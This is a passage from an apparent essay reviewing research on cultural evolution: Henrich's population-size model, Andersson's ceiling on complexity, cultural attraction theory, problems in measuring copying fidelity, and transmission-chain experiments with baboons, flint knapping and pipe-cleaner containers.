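The sea may not have cut Tasmanians off from anyone. In a comment on Andersson and Read's article, the philosopher Krist Vaesen notes that archaeologists have found no Tasmanian stone at mainland sites in Victoria from before the separation. This is only weak evidence of earlier isolation, since people can exchange ideas without carrying stone. But according to another commentator, Ian Gilligan, Henrich has conceded that his explanation fails if Tasmanians did not belong to a wider network before the separation.

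The Inuit present a different problem because the Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland, a group of only about 400 people, made a harpoon with 36 parts. Andersson and Read report that Henrich now attributes the complexity of Inuit tools to the demands of their environment.

Nobody has measured α and β for harpoons or bone points, so the harpoon does not refute Henrich's formula. A tool with many parts may be fairly easy to learn if experts teach each part well. But without those measurements, the model cannot predict how many people a particular tool requires, and researchers could make it fit almost any gain or loss afterwards.

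### Evidence from other societies

Comparing societies avoids relying on one disputed case. Andersson and Read report that several studies of hunter-gatherers found no relationship between population size and tool complexity. In Read's own analysis, the risk involved in getting food and how often groups moved accounted for more than 95% of the variation.

Defenders of the treadmill model replied that the data came mainly from the Pacific Northwest, and that researchers should count the people who learn from one another instead of those who live together. Mark Collard and his colleagues then added groups from elsewhere and used measures closer to the number of potential teachers, but still found no relationship.

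Farmers and herders fit the model better. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that among 40 such groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd also concluded that population size predicts the complexity of fishing technology on islands in Oceania. Read objected that Hawaii, which had unusually many tools, did not belong in the sample because it relied heavily on fish farming. After excluding Hawaii, he found no evidence that contact with other islands made fishhooks more complex.

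Even a strong correlation would not show that population size came first, since better tools can feed more people. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) argue that population and technology each help the other to grow. Vaesen points out that data from a single moment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Changes over time would be better evidence, but the archaeological record provides little support. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended Henrich's model to groups linked by migration, and attributed the appearance of modern human behaviour to rising population density. By the estimates they used, the population of sub-Saharan Africa grew steadily from about 160,000 years ago. Modern behaviour appeared there only about 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, then disappeared for tens of thousands of years while the population kept growing.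 In a paper summarised in Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and two colleagues conclude that no data support the inference that modern behaviour emerged during a period of population growth.

*Expanding the causal menu* cites a count by Collard and his colleagues in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. This is good evidence that population size is not the main cause of differences between toolkits, but weaker evidence that it has no effect, because the treadmill model predicts only a small effect. Doubling a population raises the α/β it can maintain by only 0.69, which a rough count of tools could easily miss.

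### Group size in the laboratory

In 2013, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the effect of group size with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people. In each round, participants could draw an arrowhead, which was simple and earned a modest but reliable score, or a fishing net, which was complex and could earn more. They could see what their group had produced in the previous round. Larger groups were more likely to keep making the net, and to keep making both objects.

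Andersson and Read object that groups of 16 performed worse than groups of 8. They also argue that chance alone, without any social learning, would produce a stronger effect of group size than the experiment found. For example, if each person independently had a 10% chance of producing a good net, at least one person would do so in 19% of pairs and 81% of groups of 16.

Derex and his colleagues replied that this kind of sampling effect is the main way they expect group size to influence culture. This defence is fair because the β ln N term in Henrich's formula is also a sampling effect (the best of many people tends to be better than the best of a few). But the reply also makes the result less informative. The experiment supports the general claim that larger groups are less likely to lose a complex skill, but it doesn't show that exceptional learners made up for copying errors.

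### Who learns from whom

Henrich's formula requires every learner to find the best person in the population, who must then train the whole next generation. This is implausible in a population of thousands. If learners instead copied people at random, they would no longer gain β ln N, and population size would not affect average skill.

Henrich argues that assuming learners copy the most skilled person works against his explanation of Tasmania's losses, because it gives small populations the best possible chance of keeping their skills. This argument is reasonable for losses, but not for gains. In *Cumulative cultural evolution and demography*, Vaesen varied the model's assumptions. According to commentators on Andersson and Read's article, he found that losses still occurred when learners were less selective, but gains disappeared.

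Even selective learners can choose only among the people they meet. Andersson and Read report that Ryan Baldini modelled populations divided into smaller networks and found that network size and the rate of copying errors mattered far more than total population. Total population had a strong effect only when innovations were rare and easy to pass on. Derex and Boyd's results with partly connected groups also suggest that the pattern of contact matters, in addition to the number of people.

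Andersson and Read doubt that most foragers' skills were ever close to the limit. Foragers live in largely self-sufficient groups of tens of people, and nearly every adult masters the skills the group depends on. A skill that needs only 20 people is not at risk if a population shrinks from 20,000 to 5,000. Read also criticises Henrich for illustrating the model with α/β ratios above 4, which make the required populations very large. At a ratio of 4, 31 people would be enough.

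Andersson and Read's other main objection is that Henrich treats how well people perform a skill as separate from how hard it is to learn. In his model, a population whose bone points get worse must keep copying an equally difficult technique until it gives up. In practice, a worse bone point may be a simpler one that is easier to copy, so the decline might stop.

### When better skills are harder to learn

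The same assumption causes trouble in the other direction. Because α never changes, a population above the threshold goes on improving forever. Mesoudi made copying harder as skill increases by multiplying α by the average skill of the previous generation, z. Skill then changes each generation by

−αz + β(0.577 + ln N)

and levels off at

(β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

With Mesoudi's illustrative values (α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and N = 100), the limit is about 1.3. A population ten times as large would raise the limit by 44%, while halving α would double it. There is no longer a threshold, because every population reaches some level of skill. A population that shrinks falls to a lower level instead of losing the skill altogether, unless the skill becomes useless below some minimum.

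Mesoudi then simulated people who must learn traits in a fixed order, as students learn arithmetic before algebra. In one set of runs, each person has 1,000 units of effort per lifetime. Copying a trait takes 5 units and each attempt to invent one takes 10. Innovation stops when the culture has almost 200 traits, because people then need all their effort to learn what others already know.

In this simulation, a larger population helps only up to a point, and it doesn't help if learners copy at random. Each trait has 100 possible versions. When learners copy the best version of each trait, having more than about 100 people makes no further difference, because somebody will probably have found the best version already. When learners instead copy everything the most successful person does, the benefit continues up to about 1,000 people.

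Mesoudi cites evidence that the burden of learning is real. The age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, and the age at which Nobel laureates finished their doctorates rose by about four years. However, real scientists can avoid part of this burden by specialising, which the simulation does not allow. Earlier advances can also make learning and invention easier. When Mesoudi included this effect, culture grew slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off.

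### A ceiling on complexity

Andersson (2013), in *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems*, starts from fidelity instead of population size and asks how complex a trait can become before copying errors destroy it. He borrows the idea of an error threshold from Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster's work on molecular evolution. Molecules that copy themselves inaccurately can preserve only short sequences, because longer sequences have more places for errors to occur. Modern cells can preserve very long DNA sequences because they have elaborate machinery for correcting errors, which the earliest replicating molecules would have lacked.

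Suppose that a trait has C parts, that a learner gets each part right with probability q, and that the trait works only if every part is right. The learner then acquires a working trait with probability q^C. More complex traits are more useful in this model and attract more learners, so complexity rises until failed attempts cancel out the advantage. Andersson calls this limit the "Glass Ceiling" and puts it at

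−1/ln q

The ceiling is about 9.5 parts when q is 0.9, 19.5 when it is 0.95 and 99.5 when it is 0.99. At the ceiling, 37% of attempts to learn the trait succeed. Andersson multiplied the formula by 0.359 to fit his simulations, so the formula predicts how the ceiling changes with fidelity better than it predicts the ceiling's exact value.

The ceiling does not stop people from adding parts. In simulations with 100 people and a q of 0.95, complexity rose past it, fewer and fewer people had a working version, and eventually, by chance, nobody did. These crashes were more common when learners strongly preferred complex traits. Higher fidelity raised the ceiling but did not prevent crashes, because people added parts until they reached the new ceiling. A larger population had little effect on complexity but made crashes rarer.

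Crashes were much less of a problem when failed learners sometimes learned a simpler version that still worked. In a population of 100, this had to happen in only 5% of failures, but a group of ten needed a much higher share. Andersson suggests that apprenticeships can have this effect if they begin with easy, useful tasks and add harder ones later. An apprentice who never masters the whole craft can still teach part of it.

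Andersson and Törnberg combined the ceiling with the treadmill. In their model, some people copy more accurately than others, and learners prefer skilled teachers to an adjustable degree. Reducing the population in stages from 5,120 to 20 lowered average complexity only from about 21 to 17, so population size mattered mainly in very small groups. When learners were less selective, a larger population only made complexity fluctuate less.

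Fidelity had a much stronger effect than population size. Andersson and Törnberg raised fidelity, q, from 0.675 to 0.975 in four equal steps, and complexity rose faster as q got closer to 1. They had no data on how much people differ in copying accuracy, so they derived the differences from the distribution of IQ scores. The exact results depend on that choice, but they think any reasonable spread would produce a similar pattern.

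Population size may matter more for the number of traits than for the complexity of each. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, separate populations invent traits and combine them when people migrate, and a small change in population size has a disproportionately large effect on the number of traits. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size had a much smaller effect when they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition of complexity instead of those in earlier models.

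### Smooth limits and sudden changes

Andersson's ceiling on complexity rises smoothly and increasingly steeply with fidelity. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the ceiling, whether errors fall from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. In the combined model, complexity moves to a new level when fidelity rises and returns to the old one when fidelity falls, so a small gain in fidelity raises the limit without removing it. Henrich's formula has a sharp threshold between decline and endless growth only because skills in that formula never become harder to copy as they improve.

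If Andersson is right, describing the gap between humans and other apes in percentage points of fidelity is misleading. Going from traits with ten parts to traits with a hundred would take a rise in q from about 0.9 to 0.99. That is only nine percentage points, but it means making a tenth as many errors, which could require a large change in cognition or teaching.

A smooth rise in the ceiling could still transform how people live. Andersson's example is that almost anyone can pick up a turtle, while hunting rabbits effectively takes more complex skills and tools. If rabbit hunting required 20 parts, it would be just out of reach at a q of 0.95, where the formula gives a ceiling of 19.5, but within reach at 0.96, where the ceiling is 24.5. A group with this small gain would have a new source of food, and archaeologists might see a sudden change even though fidelity had improved only gradually.

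## Stable traditions without faithful copying

In Andersson's model, a complex trait lasts only if enough learners get every part right. But people often copy each other loosely, and some traditions last anyway. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others developed cultural attraction theory to explain how. They argue that learners reconstruct what they observe, and a tradition lasts when different people's reconstructions converge on the same form.

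### How reconstruction stabilises a tradition

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student who copied exactly would write down the error and might pass it on. Real students tend to write the correct spelling because they already know it, so they preserve what the lecturer meant by reconstructing the spelling rather than copying it.

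Children also have to reconstruct the meanings of words. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but she has to work out from a few examples that the word applies to all dogs and not to cats. Children hear "red" applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes some reds stand out, so they settle on much the same typical red even if they learned the word from different examples. Colour vision doesn't make a typical crimson or indigo stand out in this way, and people's ideas of those colours vary more.

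An attractor is a form on which reconstructions tend to converge. The cause may be psychological, as with colour vision, or it may lie in people's surroundings, as when fishermen adapt their hooks to the local fish. Calling a form an attractor doesn't explain why reconstructions converge on it, so researchers still have to find the cause.

Attraction can also spread a new form. In one calculation by Claidière and colleagues, English speakers borrow the Latin word "data". People who hear the Latin-sounding first vowel often switch to an English-sounding one, but few switch the other way. The English-sounding version starts at 0.1% of uses and settles at 86%, even though each use of either version leads to the same number of further uses of that version.

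The philosopher and anthropologist Olivier Morin argues in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that a general ability to imitate faithfully is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions. Suppose, for example, that each generation copies the length of its fishing spears from the one before, starting at 150 cm, with random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The errors add up, and after 25 generations the standard deviation of spear length is 50 cm. More accurate copying would slow this drift but not stop it.

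Now suppose that 150 cm feels right in the hand. Each learner moves halfway from the length they saw towards 150 cm and then makes the same random error as before. The length varies around 150 cm with a standard deviation of about 11.5 cm, however many generations pass, because each generation removes half of the deviation it inherits.

In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in simulations of 100 items with two features each. When learners copied random items, the population's average drifted, even when errors were capped at 0.5% of the range of possible values. A pull towards one point kept the population stable without any preference for better items. Learners in this simulation made smaller changes the closer they were to that point, which makes stability easier to achieve than in the spear example.

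The simulations also showed that accurate copying can stabilise a population if learners choose the better of two items. Accurate copying and attraction can also work together. When learners sometimes copied with random error and sometimes moved towards the attractor, smaller copying errors kept more items close to it.

### Baboons that became better copiers

In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014), Claidière, Smith and colleagues tested whether imperfect copying could produce structured behaviour in baboons. They trained 15 baboons on a touchscreen that showed a grid of 16 squares. Four squares were red for 0.4 seconds, and the baboon then had to touch those four. It got food if at least three were correct.

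The first baboon in each chain saw 50 random patterns. The squares it touched in response to each one, right or wrong, became a pattern for the next baboon. The researchers ran six chains and analysed 12 generations of each.

The baboons reproduced 37% of the patterns without error in the first generation and 72% in the twelfth. The patterns had become easier to reproduce. In particular, more of them were tetrominoes, shapes in which all four squares are connected. Tetrominoes make up 6.2% of possible patterns, but the odds of finding one rose by about 21% per generation.

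The baboons did better on tetrominoes than on other patterns only within the chains, and this advantage grew as tetrominoes became more common. On random patterns that they saw just before their turn in a chain, they did worse on tetrominoes, so the shapes were not simply easier for them. Claidière and colleagues conclude that the shapes supported one another, making the whole set easier to learn.

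The chains also ended with different mixtures of shapes, although only two of the six clearly differed from the overall mixture after a correction for multiple tests. In a further test, the researchers repeatedly gave each baboon its own responses back. In the second half of the experiment, the odds of a tetromino were 30% higher in the chains that passed between baboons than in these single-baboon chains.

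The share of perfect copies almost doubled without any change in the baboons' abilities, which is good evidence that fidelity can be a result of cultural change as well as a cause. So p depends on what the learner is copying and is not a fixed property of a species.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how technology improves. A computer passed on the patterns, and the baboons could not see one another's responses. Every correctly copied pattern earned the same reward, so the patterns became easier to reproduce without becoming more useful. A tool also has to work, and the easiest tool to copy may not work best.

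### Rebuilding a skill from part of it

Learners can also make up for poor copying by using several sources of information about the same skill. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* distinguishes a person's actions from the results and the goal. Someone who misses a movement while watching a basket-maker may be able to infer it from the finished basket. Acerbi and Tennie call such overlapping information redundant.

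The gain from learning from several sources can be large. Suppose a basket has ten parts and a learner has an 80% chance of getting each one right from any one source. With one source, only 11% of learners get the whole basket right. With three sources that fail independently, the chance of missing a given part falls to 0.8%, and 92% of learners succeed. Real sources would often fail together, for example when the learner isn't paying attention, so the true gain would be smaller.

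Trial and error can correct a rough copy too. If learners get 20% of the parts wrong but later find and fix three-quarters of those mistakes, only 5% of the parts stay wrong. By Andersson's formula, this raises the ceiling on complexity from about 4.5 parts to 19.5. Trial and error works only when learners can tell that something is wrong. They can easily notice a leaking basket, but might not notice that an arrow poison is slightly worse.

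Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*, model skills that experts cannot fully explain, such as a style of horse-riding. Each style consists of many features, such as whether the rider raises or lowers the hands in a given situation. Some features fit together and others conflict. A beginner who gets most of the features right can feel when something doesn't fit and adjust until it does.

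A teacher therefore has to fix only a few features. In simulations with 30 features, each with two settings, the teacher fixed four, and about 70% of students then acquired all 30 correctly. If students instead copied each feature independently with the same average accuracy, they would get about 15% of the features wrong, and fewer than 1% of them would reproduce the whole practice. For 70% to succeed this way, the error rate per feature would have to be about 1%.

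In this model, students who fail to learn a practice often fail badly, because one bad habit encourages others. Miton and DeDeo suggest that a class can still preserve the practice if its members agree on the most common version and teach that. Even then, a different version occasionally becomes the most common. It is often worse and harder to teach, so the group may change its practice several times in quick succession before finding another stable one. The group is unlikely to recover the old practice except by accident.

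The constraints narrow down the possible practices, and the teacher's few instructions pick out one. A beginner who set the same four features at random would match the teacher one time in 16. But teachers have to fix 10–15% of the features, so a practice with 100 features would need at least ten instructions, and a beginner would guess all of those features correctly less than once in a thousand tries. Teaching can thus preserve a practice that hardly anyone would find alone, even though the learner reconstructs most of it.

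The model doesn't explain how such a practice would arise. The group chooses the most common version, not the best, and its practices change without steadily improving. The simulations also assume that students follow the teacher's few instructions almost perfectly. Less has to pass accurately between people in this model, but the accuracy of those instructions still matters.

### Selection among reconstructed forms

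In 2002, Henrich and Boyd replied to attraction theorists that selection can still act on a population when learners reconstruct what they see, provided there are a few strong attractors. For example, if two spear lengths feel right, 150 cm for throwing and 250 cm for thrusting, a learner who sees a 230 cm spear makes a 250 cm one. The learner copies the type of spear accurately but not its exact length.

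If people with thrusting spears have 10% more learners than people with throwing spears, the thrusting spear can spread from 1% of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. Attraction determines which types are available. Selection among them can make the best one common, but it can't by itself produce a form far from every existing attractor.

Tamariz (2019), in *Replication and Emergence in Cultural Transmission*, proposes that beginners copy actions accurately, largely without regard to their purpose, and then learn for themselves how the actions relate to their circumstances and results. An apprentice might copy how a potter holds the clay and discover only later why that grip works. On this account, knowledge can stay stable without passing directly between minds, as long as people repeat the same actions in similar environments.

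If Tamariz is right, the same skill requires both faithful copying and reconstruction. *What are cultural attractors?* describes a consensus that cultural evolution involves both processes. How much each contributes varies by subject. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* contrasts stories, which tellers change a lot, with first names, which parents usually copy exactly.

*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) used simulations to compare the two processes. Under selection, learners prefer to copy the most successful person's version. Under biased transformation, they copy anyone but tend to alter the trait in a particular direction. Both can move a whole population towards the same form, so a trait's spread is not enough to identify which process caused it. For example, portraits in which the sitter looks straight at the viewer became more common,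 but painters might have changed their own style or copied other painters who already worked that way.

Population size may help distinguish selection from attraction. In simulations by Mesoudi and by Acerbi and colleagues, selection worked faster in larger populations, while attraction worked at the same speed in populations of any size. The mixed evidence on population size and toolkits might therefore partly reflect a mixture of the two processes. The data could also be too rough to show the small effect that the treadmill model predicts.

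A better test is to trace how a trait changed. Mesoudi describes research on the sound holes of violins and their predecessors, which changed from circles in the tenth century to the modern f-shape in the eighteenth. The changes were small enough to have begun as manufacturing errors, and makers apparently copied the instruments that sounded better. In the early nineteenth century, two makers designed new violins using scientific principles, but these sounded worse. Nothing suggests that people would intuitively draw f-shaped holes, so the case favours selection over attraction.

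Some crafts also depend on people's efforts to prevent change. *The evolution of an ancient technology*, a study of traditional weaving, found that the people who passed it on were mainly concerned with reducing errors and discouraging innovation. This supports the view that complex traditions need accurate transmission. But noticing and correcting an error can also be a kind of reconstruction, so attraction may still play a role.

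### Accumulation away from what comes naturally

Attraction explains why traditions stay close to forms that people already favour, but it can hinder cumulative culture, which often requires traditions to move away from those forms. Suppose longer fishing spears work better but 150 cm still feels right, and someone makes a 170 cm spear. The table, calculated from this example, shows what happens to the extra 20 cm on average, and how long spears eventually become if each generation also adds 1 cm.

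| Share of the difference from 150 cm that each learner removes | Standard deviation after 25 generations | Extra length left after 5 generations | Eventual average length with 1 cm added per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cm | 20 cm | no limit |
| A tenth | 23 cm | 12 cm | 160 cm |
| Half | 11.5 cm | 0.6 cm | 152 cm |

A stronger pull makes a tradition more stable and leaves less room for improvement. The limit on improvement rises smoothly as learners lose less of each gain, as in Mesoudi's version of the treadmill model.

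According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Thompson and Griffiths found in experiments that when people's prior biases favoured one solution and their innovations favoured another, chains of participants converged somewhere between the two. An earlier analysis by Griffiths and his colleagues suggested that populations lose solutions that are better but less intuitive if transmission is moderately noisy.

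In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether an appealing idea could stop a population from improving. They asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. Each chain had four generations of three people, and participants saw the previous generation's scores before choosing whose advice to follow.

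Scores rose by about 17 points per generation when all the plants were grey, but did not clearly improve when the plants were coloured. Many participants matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, giving red to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution.

Participants chose the highest-scoring adviser about equally often in both conditions, 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones. The conditions differed more in the variety of solutions, about 78% of which were unique with grey plants, compared with 52% with coloured plants. Choosing good advisers could not help much when most people were exploring the same appealing idea. The chains were short, though, and the best solution was simple enough for one person to find, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a technology that took many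 generations to develop.

Mesoudi simulated a conflict of this kind over a longer period. People could adopt an intuitive but useless trait or progress through one of three series of increasingly useful traits. With attraction alone, everyone ended up with the intuitive trait. With selection alone, groups reached the top of a series. When both operated, traditions built up for a while and then collapsed back to the intuitive trait. The result depends on the assumed strengths of attraction and selection, but the simulation shows how attraction could keep a population's achievements short-lived.

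Attraction could still support accumulation if culture changes what people find natural. Students correct a lecturer's misspelling only because they have already learned the correct spelling, which few would invent themselves. Likewise, someone who grows up with nets may find it easy to reconstruct a net weight from a brief glimpse. Each trait that a population retains can make related traits easier to learn. However, people must first acquire the earlier trait, and if its form is arbitrary, they can only copy it from others.

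Enquist and colleagues' condition for persistence, that pn must exceed 1, depends on whether learners end up with the skill, however they acquire it. Reconstruction can therefore make p high even when learners copy poorly. The same population could be well above the threshold for an intuitive skill and below it for an equally useful skill that is hard to reconstruct.

Researchers also need to know which part of a tradition has to stay the same. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* reports evidence that people can build on one another's work without faithfully copying the products. However, participants in that experiment received exact copies of solutions or rules of thumb. Two people using the same rule could produce very different solutions, so comparing only their solutions would have made accurate transmission look inaccurate.

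If learners can reconstruct most of a complex skill through attraction, a population may not need to copy nearly as accurately as Andersson's ceiling suggests. At 95% accuracy per feature, only 21% of learners would copy all 30 features of a practice correctly, but 81% would get the four key features right. A species could then cross a threshold by learning to teach those four, without getting better at imitation in general. Accurate transmission would still matter as much as before for the features that learners cannot reconstruct.

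## Measuring fidelity, and experiments with people

To measure how accurately people pass on a riding style or a fishing spear, researchers must first decide which of its features count. Charbonneau (2019), in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, argues that they have no agreed way to decide, even though many of them attribute the gap between human and animal culture to a difference in fidelity.

The usual definitions of fidelity don't settle how to measure it. Kevin Laland, for example, defines fidelity as the accuracy with which learned information passes between individuals, but "accuracy" is another word for fidelity. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* defines it as the degree to which social learning preserves information. This is clearer, but researchers can't directly compare the information in two people's heads, so they have to compare what people do or make. Charbonneau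 also criticises a figure in which Laland ranks species by fidelity, with humans near the top, without giving any measurements.

### One copy, several scores

To measure fidelity, a researcher has to choose which similarities and differences to count, and Charbonneau thinks the choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Two individuals may crack nuts with stones of different weights, one sitting and one standing, and both facing north. Most people would ignore the direction, but it is less obvious whether to ignore posture or the weight of the stone. If a potter copies the shape of a water jar exactly but paints it differently, an archaeologist who studies how people carried water will call it a faithful copy, but one who studies decoration will not.

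Measured fidelity also depends on the level of detail at which researchers describe a trait. Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, call this the grain problem and illustrate it with stone arrowheads, some of which have a notch in the base. Suppose the original and the copy both have arc-shaped notches, but the notch takes up 5% of the original's length and 15% of the copy's. A researcher who records only the notch's presence or shape will score the copy as perfect, while one who sorts notches by depth, in bands of ten percentage points, will score it as a failure.

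In a hypothetical example, copies vary around the original in a bell curve. If researchers divide the possible versions into five narrow categories, 33% of copies fall into the same category as the original. With three wider categories, 68% do, and with a single category for any version of the trait, 95% do.

These scores can fall on different sides of Enquist and colleagues' threshold, which is p = 0.5 when each learner has two cultural parents. The narrow variant, at 0.33, dies out unless people keep reinventing it by mistake, while the wider type, at 0.68, survives in about 78% of the population. A village may therefore make notched arrowheads for centuries without any particular notch lasting long.

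So p has no single value, even for one skill in one population, and a claim that a skill is above the threshold has to specify which features of the skill have to survive transmission. For cumulative culture, that description has to be detailed enough to include the improvements. If deeper notches hold the shaft better, a tradition that reliably preserves "a notch" may still lose every improvement in its depth.

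Memes are units of culture that people supposedly copy exactly. Charbonneau and Bourrat accuse some supporters of the idea of choosing descriptions so coarse that copying can hardly fail. If the description is "making pasta", someone who watches a cook make lasagne and then makes ravioli has still copied successfully. Biologists have less trouble because organisms pass on their genes directly, which provides a natural level of description (Bourrat and Charbonneau 2022), but culture has no known equivalent.

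Once a researcher has chosen a level of detail, the share of copies that match is an objective measure of fidelity. Problems arise when people compare scores from different studies or talk about the fidelity of a whole species.

### Attempts at measurement

Seven years after Lewis and Laland noted the lack of data on fidelity, Charbonneau still knew of no attempt to measure the overall fidelity of any way of learning. He found only narrower measurements. For example, Jelmer Eerkens found that people don't notice, and so don't correct, copying errors of less than about 5% in properties such as an object's length.

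Even a narrow measurement may not stay the same, as the baboons showed when their patterns became easier to copy.

The units also differ and can't be converted into one another. Researchers count the letters that change when people pass on a word, but measure arrowheads in centimetres and degrees. The psychologists Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people rate the similarity of spaghetti towers on a scale from one to seven.

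Charbonneau points out that whether imitation or emulation is more faithful depends on the task. Emulation means aiming for the same result without copying the actions, and researchers usually assume it is less faithful. But if a box opens either by lifting a door or by sliding it, and researchers record only which of the two a learner does, emulation scores as well as imitation. Imitation does better when learners cannot work out the actions from the result. In stone knapping, emulation may do better, because every stone is different and a learner who copied the exact movements would ruin the tool.

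It can even be unclear whether a learner has imitated or emulated. In a well-known experiment, infants watched an adult switch on a light box with her forehead, and most of them then used their heads instead of their hands. This counts as imitation if the action is described simply as using the head. Charbonneau and Bourrat describe unpublished work in which György Gergely and Ildikó Király recorded which part of the head the infants used. They mostly used the mouth or nose, so by this finer description they were emulating.

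The way adults present a task also affects how exactly children copy it. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes an experiment in which preschool children copied a demonstration more exactly when the experimenters presented it as a convention than when they presented it as a means to an end.

A defender of the fidelity account could reply that humans might copy more accurately than apes for any trait and at any level of detail. Charbonneau and Bourrat accept that this may be true, but say it would describe the human advantage without explaining it. People might copy better because they pay more attention, practise for longer or can ask questions. This objection matters little for the threshold models, which don't depend on what makes p high. It is more serious for the claim that better copying set humans apart, because that claim is meant to identify what changed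 in our ancestors.

Charbonneau suggests comparing different ways of learning the same tradition, then checking whether the ranking holds for other traditions and species. Several experiments with people have made the first comparison.

### What learners need to see

Most of the experiments with people use transmission chains, like the earlier one with stories. The experimenters control what passes along the chain, such as a finished object, a demonstration or an explanation. They then check whether performance rises, which means people are building on what earlier participants did, or falls, which means they are losing it.

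Caldwell and Millen used chains of participants in 2009 to test whether people have to see how others work. Each participant had five minutes to build a paper aeroplane before the next one took over. Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020) write in *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution* that improvement did not require imitation or teaching in this task, or in experiments with home-made baskets and spaghetti towers. The tower task comes from *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, in which children copied a design without having seen the actions that produced it.

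Lucas and colleagues count these results against the view that cumulative culture requires high-fidelity social learning. I think they show only that the participants could do without demonstrations. Someone who only inspects a finished paper aeroplane can still copy it accurately, because it displays nearly everything a person needs to know to fold another. The results therefore don't show that the participants could do without accuracy.

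### Stone flakes and speech

A finished stone flake reveals little about how to make one. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, had 184 students strike sharp flakes from lumps of flint with a hammerstone. The students learned in chains, six in each of five conditions, most with up to five people and some with up to ten. Experimenters trained in the craft taught the first person in each chain. Participants had five minutes to learn, made as many good flakes as they could from one lump, and then helped the next person.

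The table gives the estimates for the first learner in a chain.

| Condition | What the learner had | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Usable flakes per 100 blows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3 |
| Imitation or emulation | A view of the tutor at work | 18.3 | 58% | 4 |
| Basic teaching | A tutor who could also slow down, turn and adjust the learner's grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6 |
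| Gestural teaching | Gestures as well | 21.7 | 72% | 7 |
| Verbal teaching | Speech as well | 25.2 | 73% | 10 |

Learners who watched the tutor did not clearly do better than those who looked at the flakes. Teaching helped, most of all when the tutor could speak. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too fast for an observer to pick up the details that matter, such as where it lands and at what angle. A tutor who can name the angle can draw the learner's attention to it, and the learner can then do the same for the next person.

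The advantage had disappeared by the fifth learner, when performance was similar in all conditions. In the chains that used speech, people said less and less about the task, and less of their advice was correct. Advice about the edge of the stone lasted longer than advice about the angle or about the ridges that guide the force of the blow. People were passing on the outline of the skill but losing the details, so a coarse measure of fidelity would have missed much of the decline.

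Morgan and colleagues think the benefits of teaching faded because the learning time was short, since real knappers take years to master the craft. They expect the benefits would have lasted longer with more practice, but they can't rule out that performance in the different conditions would eventually have converged.

Each participant in the chains had only one tutor, which probably contributed too. The experiment therefore compares how fast skills fade under different kinds of teaching, but it can't show whether any of these kinds of teaching would sustain knapping in a group.

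### Whether harder tasks need more teaching

Teaching seems to matter for flint and not for paper aeroplanes, which suggests that its value depends on how difficult the task is. But the two experiments differed in many other ways. A study by Caldwell and two colleagues, summarised by Lucas and colleagues, offers a more direct comparison. People could copy simple knots by looking at finished ones, but needed an expert to teach them a complex knot. The study didn't test whether anyone improved the knots.

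Lucas and colleagues did test for improvement, using two kinds of container for carrying marbles. One was a floating container made from a sheet of waterproof paper, and the other was a carrier made from 30 pipe cleaners, whose fuzzy surface hides how they join. In a pilot study, beginners could reproduce a paper container by inspecting it, but could reproduce a pipe-cleaner carrier accurately only if its maker taught them.

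In the main experiment, 600 people worked in 60 chains of ten. They could inspect earlier containers, watch people build them, or talk to the builders, always for a total of seven minutes. Another 24 people worked alone and each made ten containers.

The paper containers improved at about the same rate in every condition. With pipe cleaners, the chains with teaching kept up with the people working alone, but the chains that relied on inspecting or watching improved more slowly. Teaching was clearly better than watching, but not clearly better than inspecting. The comparison with watching was slightly unfair, because keeping the times equal meant the watchers missed part of the building process.

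Teaching had a clearer effect after somebody made an unusually good carrier. The carriers that followed tended to be worse in every condition, but the drop was smaller with teaching, which is close to what Tomasello's ratchet requires.

Unlike most such studies, this one measured similarity separately from performance, by asking other people to rate how alike two paper containers were. Participants copied successful containers more closely than unsuccessful ones. Fidelity therefore depended partly on choice, and a low similarity score could mean that people saw no reason to copy. Averaging the scores for good and bad designs would understate how accurately participants could copy a design they thought worth copying.

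The experiment has only one simple and one complex task, and the two differ in more than complexity. The chains also did not achieve anything beyond the reach of one person. The last people in the teaching chains made carriers about as good as those that solitary participants made on their tenth attempt. The result meets Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria for cumulative culture, but not definitions that require a product no individual could invent.

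### Improvement without understanding

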